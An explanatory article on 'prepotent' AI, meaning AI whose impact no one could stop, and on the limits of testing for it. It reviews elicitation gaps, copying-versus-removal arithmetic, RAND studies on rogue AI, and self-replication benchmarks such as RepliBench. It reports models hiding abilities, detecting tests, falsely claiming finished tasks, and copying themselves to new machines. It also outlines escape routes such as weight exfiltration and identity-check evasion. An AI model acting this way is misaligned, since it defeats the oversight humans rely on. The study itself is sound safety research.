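# Detecting whether an AI system is approaching prepotence before it is deployed

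## What prepotence means and how it could go unrecognized

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. Prepotent AI is hypothetical. Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of how technical research might lower the risk of human extinction. They defined prepotent AI by its effect on the world rather than by how it works inside, so that the concept would stay useful even if the methods for building AI changed.

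Developers could release a prepotent system without malice if they did not know what they had built. Critch and Krueger call this unrecognized prepotence. Nobody could undo the release of such a system, so its prepotence has to be recognized beforehand. The practical problem is what evidence could reveal it.

### The definition

The first clause, "at least as impactful as humanity", compares an AI system's impact with everything humans have done to the planet, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An AI system that knocked out a country's banks for a month would do terrible damage and still fall far short. The clause concerns only the size of the impact, so a beneficial change can meet it too. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagined a technology that builds infrastructure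 around the world to take care of people's health and education, and that nobody can stop. He counted it as prepotent, though humanity might survive it indefinitely.

The second clause, "unstoppable to humanity", means that once the system is in use, no collection of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation. Critch and Krueger add that this must hold even if everyone in the collective suddenly agreed that the transformation should end. Changing its form does not count as stopping it, so people living with a prepotent system might still have some power to steer the transformation.

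The proviso distinguishes things people cannot stop from harmful things that continue because people disagree about ending them or profit from them. Electricity transformed the world, but in the interview Critch thought humans could probably give it up if they all decided to do so today. The transition would be very difficult. An AI technology on which people depended more deeply might be impossible to stop, and Critch called this kind of entanglement a major route to prepotence.

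Prepotence depends on what would happen if a system were deployed, so a system can be prepotent while it is still in the laboratory. It also depends on humanity's ability to control the system, so it can appear without any change to the software. Critch and Krueger mention a conflict among humans that destroys the resources or coordination they would have needed to keep an AI technology in check. Even a thorough test of the software alone would not measure this change.

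### What prepotence does not require

Critch and Krueger compare prepotence with the older concept of transformative AI, a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI corresponds roughly to only the first clause of their definition of prepotence. Critch's example in the interview was a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that every roof gets them and the world stops needing fossil fuels. This would change relations between states and much else, but people could stop the robot by not answering the door, so it is transformative without being prepotent.

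The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger don't start from this concept because an AI technology could threaten human survival with only some of those abilities. They also note that Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume it is close to a rational agent. In a short summary of their report, Critch described prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. "Weaker" here means that fewer abilities could be enough. A human-level system isn't necessarily prepotent, since one that ran in a single building with a working off switch might be quite easy to stop. Whether a superintelligence could lack prepotence is less clear, and the blog essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing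 Existential Risks from AI* leaves open whether that idea is even meaningful.

An AI system can also be prepotent without being an agent. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which may or may not cooperate and may have different makers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) addresses the same danger but uses the narrower notion of "agentic planning", which covers systems that have objectives, use an internal model of the world to plan for them, and carry out those plans. A tester using that notion would look for goals and plans. Under Critch and Krueger's definition, the tester would also have to consider many simple programs whose combined effect nobody planned.

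Recent writing more often uses a related term, loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. Only the cases where regaining control is impossible overlap with prepotence. Stix, Hallensleben and Ortega (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, similarly distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. Prepotence falls between the two, because people could not contain a prepotent system but might survive it. Much of the available evidence concerns loss of control, often of a kind that people could still contain.

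### Three kinds of ability that could be enough

Critch and Krueger think a prepotent system can probably be built. They reason that humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, and that nothing about that process makes human control over the physical environment impossible to surpass. They name three classes of ability that might make a system prepotent, but do not claim that the list is complete.

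Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new and independent research. A system with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also become prepotent by expanding its activity in the physical world until humans could not contend with it, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry. In the interview, Critch described a small factory that makes more factories, does its own science and eventually builds weapons to defend itself.

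Replication speed is an AI system's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a virus, which can destroy a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make more copies of itself. The virus doesn't need to be more generally intelligent than its host, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. The analogy shows that a machine could in principle do the same without general intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that such a machine is near. Critch found this route less plausible than technological autonomy, though he held no strong position.

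Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the highly influential language of one human being. This class is hard to reconcile with the unanimity proviso, because if everybody agreed to stop a system and acted on the agreement, persuasion would no longer help it. One possible answer, suggested by Critch's description in the interview, is that the system would use threats, offers and whispered remarks to break up every agreement before anyone could carry it out. Whether that makes the system unstoppable depends on how long the imagined agreement lasts, which the definition doesn't specify.

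Critch and Krueger's list gives testers places to look, but no threshold for alarm in any of the three classes. It does not specify how fast copying would have to be, or how far ahead of human science a system would have to get.

### How developers could miss it

Critch and Krueger classify their extinction scenarios with a decision tree about the people who built the technology. The first question is whether a single team was mainly responsible. If so, the second is whether that team failed to recognize, before the technology was both deployed and prepotent, that it would be or become prepotent. If it did, the event is "Type 1b", unrecognized prepotence. The tree covers only prepotent systems that humanity could not survive, which they call misaligned prepotent AI, but developers could make the same mistake about a system that people would survive.

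Developers can fail to recognize prepotence in two ways. A system may already be prepotent when they release it, because they never tried to assess this or assessed it wrongly. Or it may be harmless at release and unexpectedly become prepotent later, even if the test before release was accurate. The developers might lack information about how the system interacts with the world after release, pay too little attention to that information, or study it closely and still fail to predict that the system will become prepotent.

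In another of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning work, which is not prepotent because it lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger classify this scenario as a different type because no single team was responsible, but it is still relevant to testing. Group A could have examined its own system with great care and found no sign of prepotence, because the missing ability depended on Group B's algorithm.

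For this reason Critch and Krueger use "deployment event" to cover both the release of a prepotent system and the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. A developer who checks only at launch would miss the second kind. Once it happens, humanity can no longer stop the change, and its position may be much the same as if someone had released a prepotent system outright. They also describe a sequence in which a deployed system may first become transformative, while people can still reverse its effects, then prepotent, and later unsurvivable. These steps may coincide, or there may be time between them for people to act.

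*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, has a similar category for impacts that are "bigger than expected". In one of its invented stories, a chatbot that advises people about stress does well in a six-month trial. An open-source version then appears online that anyone can run without an internet connection, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. It gives the same advice to whole groups of friends, who take it far more seriously than isolated users did in the trial, and many of them leave their jobs or schools together. The harm in this story is nowhere near prepotence, but it comes about in an ordinary way. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so it could not have shown what happened when they all used the bot at once.

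Developers who mistake a prepotent system for a modest tool will also choose safeguards suited to a modest tool. Critch and Krueger conclude that a system with unrecognized prepotence is relatively likely to be one that humanity could not survive. In what they call the Human Fragility Argument, they reason that humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, that most possible states of the Earth lie outside that range, and that a system transforming the planet without careful guidance would probably push conditions outside it. The argument's weak point is its reliance on what is possible, since developers do not pick systems at random from everything that could exist. Critch and Krueger accept that the real odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. Their argument is strongest when prepotence goes unrecognized, because nobody has then based that effort on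 the system's actual abilities.

Developers could also miss prepotence because the system's behaviour hides it. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this could happen, both of which can be described without attributing intentions to the machine. First, a selection process might favour systems that obscure abilities people would consider dangerous. For instance, if a laboratory discards every version that displays such an ability, the remaining versions will include any that have the ability but do not display it. Second, a system that can plan and reason about people might learn, while pursuing its assigned objective, to work around the measures meant to keep prepotent systems out of use. This warning was speculative in 2020. Experimenters have since begun to study hidden ability directly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models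 can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy.

Human judgement is the remaining source of error. Without a developed science for assessing prepotence, developers would have to rely on intuition about their own experiments, and Critch has separately pointed to two biases that could mislead them. One is the illusion of control, described by the psychologist Ellen Langer in 1975, in which people expect to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. A 1996 meta-analysis by Paul Presson and Victor Benassi covered 53 experiments on it. This bias matters because prepotence is, by definition, a loss of human control. The other is scope insensitivity, in which intuitive judgements respond poorly to orders of magnitude. A developer might feel much the same unease about a system that could harm thousands of people and one that could harm billions.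 Scope insensitivity can push estimates up as well as down. Critch is inferring from psychology experiments that these biases would also affect AI developers.

### How a modern model is tested

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterward.

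A language model on its own only turns input into output. To make it act, developers put it inside a harness (or scaffold), software that supplies tools and memory and lets the model work in steps. The model produces a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI agents, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to things like code, file systems and browsers. This access lets a system take actions that a chatbot would only describe.

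A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The tester chooses tasks that stand in for a worrying ability, such as setting up a working copy of a model on a rented server. The tester then gives the model a harness and a limited amount of time and computing power, lets it try, usually more than once, and records how often it succeeds. Researchers use a separate term, propensity, for what the system tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that success at a task shows little by itself about when a system would attempt it, or whether deploying the system would allow serious consequences.

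Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, better tools, extra computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model did in a test and what it could do under the best conditions. A success proves that the model has the ability, at least in that setting, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test did not bring it out.

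Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. Someone can therefore get better performance today from weights that a laboratory tested last year. A system could gain dangerous abilities this way after release, as in the second of Critch and Krueger's cases. For the same reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends assessing the whole configured system, with the permissions and components it will have in use, and not the model alone.

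No test measures prepotence directly, because a true trial would mean releasing the system and finding out whether anyone could stop it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and its quality is uneven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored published experiments on how validly they measure the abilities that loss of control would require, and reached a judgement of "weak plausibility". The review attributes this judgement to the immaturity of evaluation science and explicitly does not present it as a finding of low risk.

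One approach is to test the ingredients separately and combine the results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, using 29 tasks that covered 13 aspects of behaviour, grouped into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They multiplied the three group scores into one number for each of 13 models. Then they ran the models through 400 contained simulations, counting a failure only when a model both completed a risky objective and went undetected by a monitoring model. The combined score correlated strongly with average failure rates (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less strongly (0.57) when they compared individual models on individual scenarios.

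Short, simple component tests can therefore predict how a model behaves in longer, more elaborate ones. But the longer tests were still simulations, and none of them measured whether humanity could have stopped the model afterwards. Multiplying the component scores also means that a system scoring near zero on misaligned motive would score near zero overall, however high its capability score. Critch and Krueger avoid assuming that a motive is necessary, and the virus in their analogy has none.

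## What reasoning alone shows about testing for unstoppable impact

Testing directly whether a system is prepotent would mean releasing it, so testers look instead for abilities that a prepotent system would need. Logic alone is enough to determine much of what these indirect tests can and cannot show.

### Why nobody can run the direct test

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model is prepotent. Its staff can run the model, watch it and switch it off. Switching it off shows that they control their own machines, but it is no evidence about whether anyone could stop the model once copies were running on other people's machines.

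Whether a model is prepotent also depends on how well people can stop it. The same model might be prepotent if the companies that rent out computing power don't check their customers and can't cut them off quickly, but not if they check customers and can cut any of them off within minutes. Critch and Krueger describe a slower change of this kind, human enfeeblement, in which people grow physically and mentally weaker as machines take over most work. They suggest tracking measures such as attention span, numeracy and literacy across the population to detect it.

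A realistic trial would need the open internet, real money, members of the public who did not know about the experiment, and defenders doing their best to stop the model. If the model were prepotent, the trial would cause the transformation that the experimenters had hoped to detect in advance. The experimenters also could not recreate the situation specified in the definition, in which every living human suddenly agrees to stop the system.

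Simulations avoid the danger by leaving out parts of the real world, and it is hard to know beforehand which omissions matter. Even malicious programs far simpler than a modern AI model, such as the Morris worm in the early days of the internet and the more recent NotPetya, have had wider effects than their operators anticipated.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined this gap across 19 studies. None had high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the same result outside the experiment. The review concludes that responsible research may never reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. If so, the evidence would be weak because of limits on what researchers can safely try.

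A staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks the system at each one, avoids part of the difficulty. It works if the system becomes harder to stop gradually and someone is measuring that change. If the system becomes unstoppable between two checks, the earlier checks will have been falsely reassuring.

### Testing for the steps a route requires

Evaluators usually test for prepotence indirectly, by dividing a route to it into steps and testing the ability behind each one. To spread by copying, for example, a system would have to get hold of its own weights, find computers able to run them, start the new copies, and keep enough of them running while people tried to remove them. If the system truly cannot do one of these things, and no person or other program does it for the system, it cannot become prepotent by that route.

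Success on every step is a reason for alarm, but it does not prove that a system is prepotent. The system has shown each ability separately, under conditions the testers chose, and usually with nobody working against it. It might fail if it had to combine the steps against determined opposition.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) formalizes the method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The paper arranges the relevant abilities in a graph whose arrows show how one ability depends on or influences another. Testers design and run tasks for these abilities, then convert each result into a probability that the model can do the task. If the model lacks an ability that the harm requires, developers can make an inability argument, which is the kind they have mainly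 used so far.

The logic holds only when the step is necessary, and testers can easily confuse a step with one way of taking it. For example, the route requires a computer, but there are many ways to get one. A model that fails to rent a server might still run on one that a human supporter provides.

Closing one route leaves the others open, so testers need to find a missing ability on every route. The more routes there are, the more likely it is that at least one finding is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that testers know of three routes and find one missing ability on each, and that each finding has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is then about 27%. If they found two missing abilities on each route, the chance that both findings were wrong on at least one route would drop to about 3%. But the findings are unlikely to be independent,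 because a single badly built test harness could spoil all the tests.

The greater weakness is that the list of routes may be incomplete. One of Critch and Krueger's own scenarios, in which autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions, including in mining, oil drilling and forestry, doesn't fit neatly into their three classes of ability. If some combination of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, humans would lose their trading leverage over it, and the machine economy as a whole might be prepotent. No single corporation would have to copy itself at great speed, outdo the world's scientists or manipulate a nation, so a tester could check each one against the list and find none of these abilities.

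### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Everything so far assumes that testers can establish that a model lacks an ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that current methods cannot establish this. They say a test gives a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out everything the model could do. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

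The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A tester who had taken 5% as the ceiling would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of twenty. However, this is one type of flaw on one benchmark, and most changes of harness bring smaller gains.

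A model may also pick up a missing skill from the material it is working with, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system might narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task and look safe, yet reach the required level through in-context learning. This undermines the step-by-step method in particular, because that method relies on a failure at one step being permanent.

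The argument has exceptions. Some inabilities follow from how a model is built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that tests could, in principle, assess what malicious people might do with an existing model. The testers would have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. This is conceivable if they have tools and versions of the model that the attackers lack. If such testers failed to draw out an ability, that would be some evidence that attackers would fail too, but it would not establish the model's full ability.

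That exception helps little with prepotence. A system acting on its own might use its abilities better than any human tester could elicit them. Further training on a dangerous task can bring out hidden skill when people can supply examples of success, but nobody has examples of a method that humans have not discovered. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers may not know what to look for. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that people would miss.

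Many testers look for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and leave time to prepare. This works only if the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability is wide enough, and if tests are frequent enough to catch the precursor first. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap may be narrower than expected, so a model crosses it between scheduled tests. Or both abilities may appear together because they have a common cause, such as a better elicitation method that improves both.

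Testing a model just before public release may be too late. A powerful model with harmful aims might get around a company's internal security and transfer its weights to an unmonitored server while staff are still training it or using it in-house.

### What defenders could do

Whether a system is unstoppable depends as much on the people trying to stop it as on the system itself. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. It describes how AI agents that multiply and operate outside human control could cause harm. A population of such agents can survive even if each copy is easy to delete, as long as new copies appear faster than people remove them.

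*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI population that has already spread worldwide. It assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat. The responses are detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer judged none of them likely to be reliable.

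Electromagnetic pulses would do enormous harm to infrastructure that people need, other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack, and nobody can predict how much shielded equipment would survive. An internet shutdown would be difficult to achieve and would paralyse essential services. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to eradicate it without the internet.

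Vermeer found the AI tools more promising, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and the other would find and delete the rogue AI. The second kind might have whole data centres available, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could get. But the tool would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and also remain under human control, and Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible.

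These findings address a narrower question than the definition of prepotence does. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and all non-technical ones. Prepotence depends on what humanity could do if everyone agreed, and Vermeer expects that planning with other countries in advance would open further options. His study gives reason to doubt that a dependable emergency measure exists today, but it does not establish that humanity acting together would be unable to stop such a system.

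Defences can also improve. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is more optimistic that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. The two RAND studies do not contradict each other, because preparing infrastructure beforehand is a different problem from removing an AI that is already everywhere. If the safeguards worked, they might prevent a model from being prepotent, and a test result from before they existed would then overstate the danger.

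Defenders must understand what is happening before they can respond, whatever resources they have. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene in time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, published in 2025, participants played a committee of senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, but RAND gave players the answer only in the second turn, about a week later in game time. The designers chose that delay, so it is not a forecast of how long real investigators would take.

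### A simple model of copying and removal

A little arithmetic shows why delay matters so much. The following model is illustrative and does not describe any actual system. Let N₀ be the number of copies at the start, b the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and d the rate at which defenders remove them. After t days the number of copies is

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b−d)t)

If the copies would double every day with nobody removing them, the copying rate b is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 a day. The population shrinks only if the removal rate d is larger than b. Since the average copy survives for 1/d days, defenders must keep that average below about 1.4 days, which means removing more than half of all the copies every day.

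| Average life of a copy | Share of copies removed each day | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | Doubles daily; grows a thousandfold in about 10 days |
| 2.9 days | 29% | Doubles every 2 days; grows a thousandfold in about 20 days |
| 1.4 days | 50% | Stays level |
| 0.7 days | 75% | Halves daily; shrinks to a thousandth in about 10 days |

In the second row, defenders remove copies at half the rate needed to keep the population constant. They delete more than a quarter of the copies every day, but the population still grows quickly. If they start a week late, daily doubling will already have multiplied the population by 128.

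An experimenter could estimate the copying rate b, within limits, by letting a model copy itself on an isolated network. But this test would not measure the removal rate d, which depends on how fast administrators notice intruders, whether companies share information, and what the law allows them to switch off. Depending on d, a population with the same measured b could die out in a fortnight or overrun the defenders.

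The model leaves out a great deal, including limits on hardware. Every real copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it. If the computers within reach can hold K copies, and growth slows as they fill up, the population levels off at K(1 − d/b), which is half of K when the removal rate is half the copying rate. If only a few thousand suitable machines are within reach, the thousandfold growth in the table may never happen.

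Both rates would also change as each side adapted. Defenders might fix the weakness that let the copies in, and the copies might find another. Removal would be uneven, because some copies would sit on machines that nobody inspects. A population that doubled daily would recover in less than a week from a single clean-up that deleted 99% of it, so eradicating a population is a very different task from containing it.

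But a population that nobody can eradicate may be far from prepotent. A few thousand copies could hide on neglected servers, earning just enough from petty fraud to pay for their computing, and people might never find the last one. The copies would be a lasting nuisance but would not transform the Earth, and people could live with them as long as defenders kept their number low. The number of copies is also a poor guide to the other routes, since a system with extraordinary influence over governments might need only a few copies.

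### Degrees short of prepotence

Stix and colleagues built a scale that separates how bad an event is from how hard it is to stop. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which includes preventing the AI from doing anything further and halting whatever it has already set in motion. The mildest of the scale's three degrees is deviation, which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. The two more serious degrees are the bounded and strict loss of control described earlier.

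To place real scenarios on the scale, a review of 130 works identified 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of the economic damage, which was used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The upper limit of deviation is about $1.4 billion, which is the US government's $1 billion damage threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. The far end of the scale is human extinction, valued at $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended there.

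Stix and colleagues use one figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, which creates a problem they partly acknowledge. Their graph cannot represent the hidden copies on neglected servers, which would be very persistent but not very severe. It records what people have written about and does not show how severity and persistence vary independently.

Prepotence fits the scale imperfectly as well. A prepotent system would score highest on persistence, but economic damage is the wrong measure of its impact, since the unstoppable health and education infrastructure that Critch describes might cause none. Persistence also covers only whether people can interrupt the harm, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones up again. Critch and Krueger also ask whether people could reverse the system's impact.

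Separating persistence from severity is still useful for interpreting test results. Evidence that a model can resist removal bears on persistence, but testers would need other evidence about what the model could do if it survived before drawing conclusions about severity.

### Ability and power

One objection to all testing for abilities is that a high score is a long way from unstoppable impact, because people and institutions decide how much a system gets to do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it and from their gradual adoption by people and organisations. He sees a big gap between models and products, and notes that evaluating a model does not reveal whether the products are useful. In their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor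 also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment.

The objection is correct that test scores cannot establish prepotence, because a system could pass every test for a necessary condition and still not be prepotent. The objection is weaker as a reason for reassurance, and critics have several replies.

*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks often fail to measure real-world usefulness, that models can be capable without being reliable, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. But it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's eventual impact, which could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This argument is about the size of the change and leaves open whether people could stop it.

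A more direct reply is that slow adoption holds a system back only while humans decide what it can access. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that a highly autonomous system could gain tools and access that its deployer never meant to provide. A system that spread by copying itself would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it. This reply assumes abilities that testers would first have to demonstrate, so its strength depends heavily on the results of capability tests.

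People may also hand over the power themselves. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into higher-stakes work, with wider permissions. If so, slow adoption changes the timing more than the outcome, and could still lead to the deep dependence that Critch regarded as a major route to prepotence. Slow adoption does give people time to notice the dependence and keep alternatives working, but whether they would use that time depends on institutions and can't be determined by testing a model.

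This is another reason to assess a system together with its permissions. Stix and colleagues base their recommendations on what a system can access, because they consider current knowledge of dangerous abilities and tendencies too limited to rely on. They recommend that developers examine where a system will work, which resources it can use, and which actions it may take without asking. An operator can check much of this directly, without elicitation, but the check covers only access that somebody knowingly granted.

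## Tests of self-replication and resource acquisition

An AI system would have to complete a series of concrete steps to spread by copying itself, and testers can set most of them as tasks. This makes self-replication an easier route to prepotence to test than scientific ability or influence over nations, which have no such list of steps. The tests cover autonomous replication, in which a system sets up working copies of itself on new computers without human help, and resource acquisition, in which it obtains money, computing power or access for its own continued operation. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers moved from testing separate skills to running the whole sequence on real machines.

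### Early tests of separate skills

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team (now METR) built four simple agents by giving language models tools. They tested whether the agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They also warned that once a system has these abilities, testers may find it much harder to establish limits on what else it can do. Such a system could obtain computers and tools beyond those its testers chose.

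Google DeepMind ran similar tasks, which it called self-proliferation tasks, on its Gemini 1.0 models in 2024, and OpenAI did so on its o1 and o3-mini models the following winter. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers judged the risk to be minimal after finding that the models completed few of the key tasks, mainly because they were weak at planning, solving problems and persisting.

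Some of these tasks fell well short of replication. One was to install an openly available language model on a new machine. Pan and colleagues object that such a model cannot copy itself without a harness, so completing the task shows a useful skill but does not produce a new replicator.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its *RepliBench* benchmark (2025) by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. AISI kept dividing each requirement until it reached something it could set as a task. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks in four domains. AISI counts 86 individual tasks in one part of its announcement and 65 in another.

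| Domain | What the system would have to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new machines | Set up working copies across a network, each able to do the same |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
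| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control for long periods | Build software that coordinates a network of machines |

AISI ran all the tests in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment companies. This kept the tests safe, but a simulated company may be easier or harder to deal with than a real one.

The scoring method was pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of the ten works is

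1 − (1 − p)^10

which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. A model can therefore score 50% on a task that it fails fourteen times out of fifteen. Such a generous standard makes sense for steps that a system could repeat cheaply, such as applying for accounts. It makes less sense where one failure would give the system away, as it might when taking weights out of a guarded laboratory.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

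If AISI's breakdown of the problem is right, a model's failure on some of these tasks supports the argument that it cannot replicate itself. AISI does not claim that success on all of them would guarantee replication.

Some of the failures, however, had causes other than inability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or left out parts that seemed ethically dubious. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. An evaluator who recorded only the scores would have attributed all of these failures to a lack of skill.

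Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to a December 2025 AISI report cited by Air and colleagues. The report recorded no case of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

A model's score on replication tests is different from its chance of escaping and multiplying. If replication took four independent stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in a single try only 13% of the time. Its chance would be higher if it could repeat failed stages and lower if defenders were trying to stop it.

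### Money and identity checks

To rent computers honestly, an AI system would need an account, a means of payment and often proof of identity. The models tested in RepliBench handled the steps with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose machines of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments.

Getting money was harder. The models had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, which is weak evidence about real people. Every model failed the identity check, a simple version of the "know your customer" procedure that banks use, which required a photograph and a matching identity document. AISI concluded that models without human helpers would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system. It expected the identity check to become less of an obstacle, because image generators had improved since it ran the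 tests. The models also struggled to get weights past more realistic defences and to build a deployment from scratch that would keep running.

An AI system would need little money to keep a copy of itself running. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single data-centre processor, enough to run a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would therefore need to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day to cover its own rent, and more to fund another copy.

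Identity checks can block a model only if it tries to rent computers itself. A person could pass the check on the model's behalf, or the model could run on computers without their owners' permission. Later experiments tested the second route, so they leave out the hardest part of RepliBench.

### Copying with access already granted

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes the experiment, which had not been peer reviewed. The team placed Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) in a harness and instructed each to replicate. Llama produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and Qwen in nine. In one variation, the researchers told a model to make its copy repeat the process, which could in principle continue indefinitely.

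Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, then extended the test to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. They counted a copy only if it included both the model's weights and its harness (the agent software around the model), ran as a separate system that would survive the end of the original, and responded to new instructions. Each system had to log in to a target machine, transfer the files, start the model and then start the harness, without being told how and without help once the trial had begun.

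Pan and colleagues chose mainly open-weight models, because a copied harness that relies on a company's server stops working if the company turns the server off. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each system had ten trials, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 40%.

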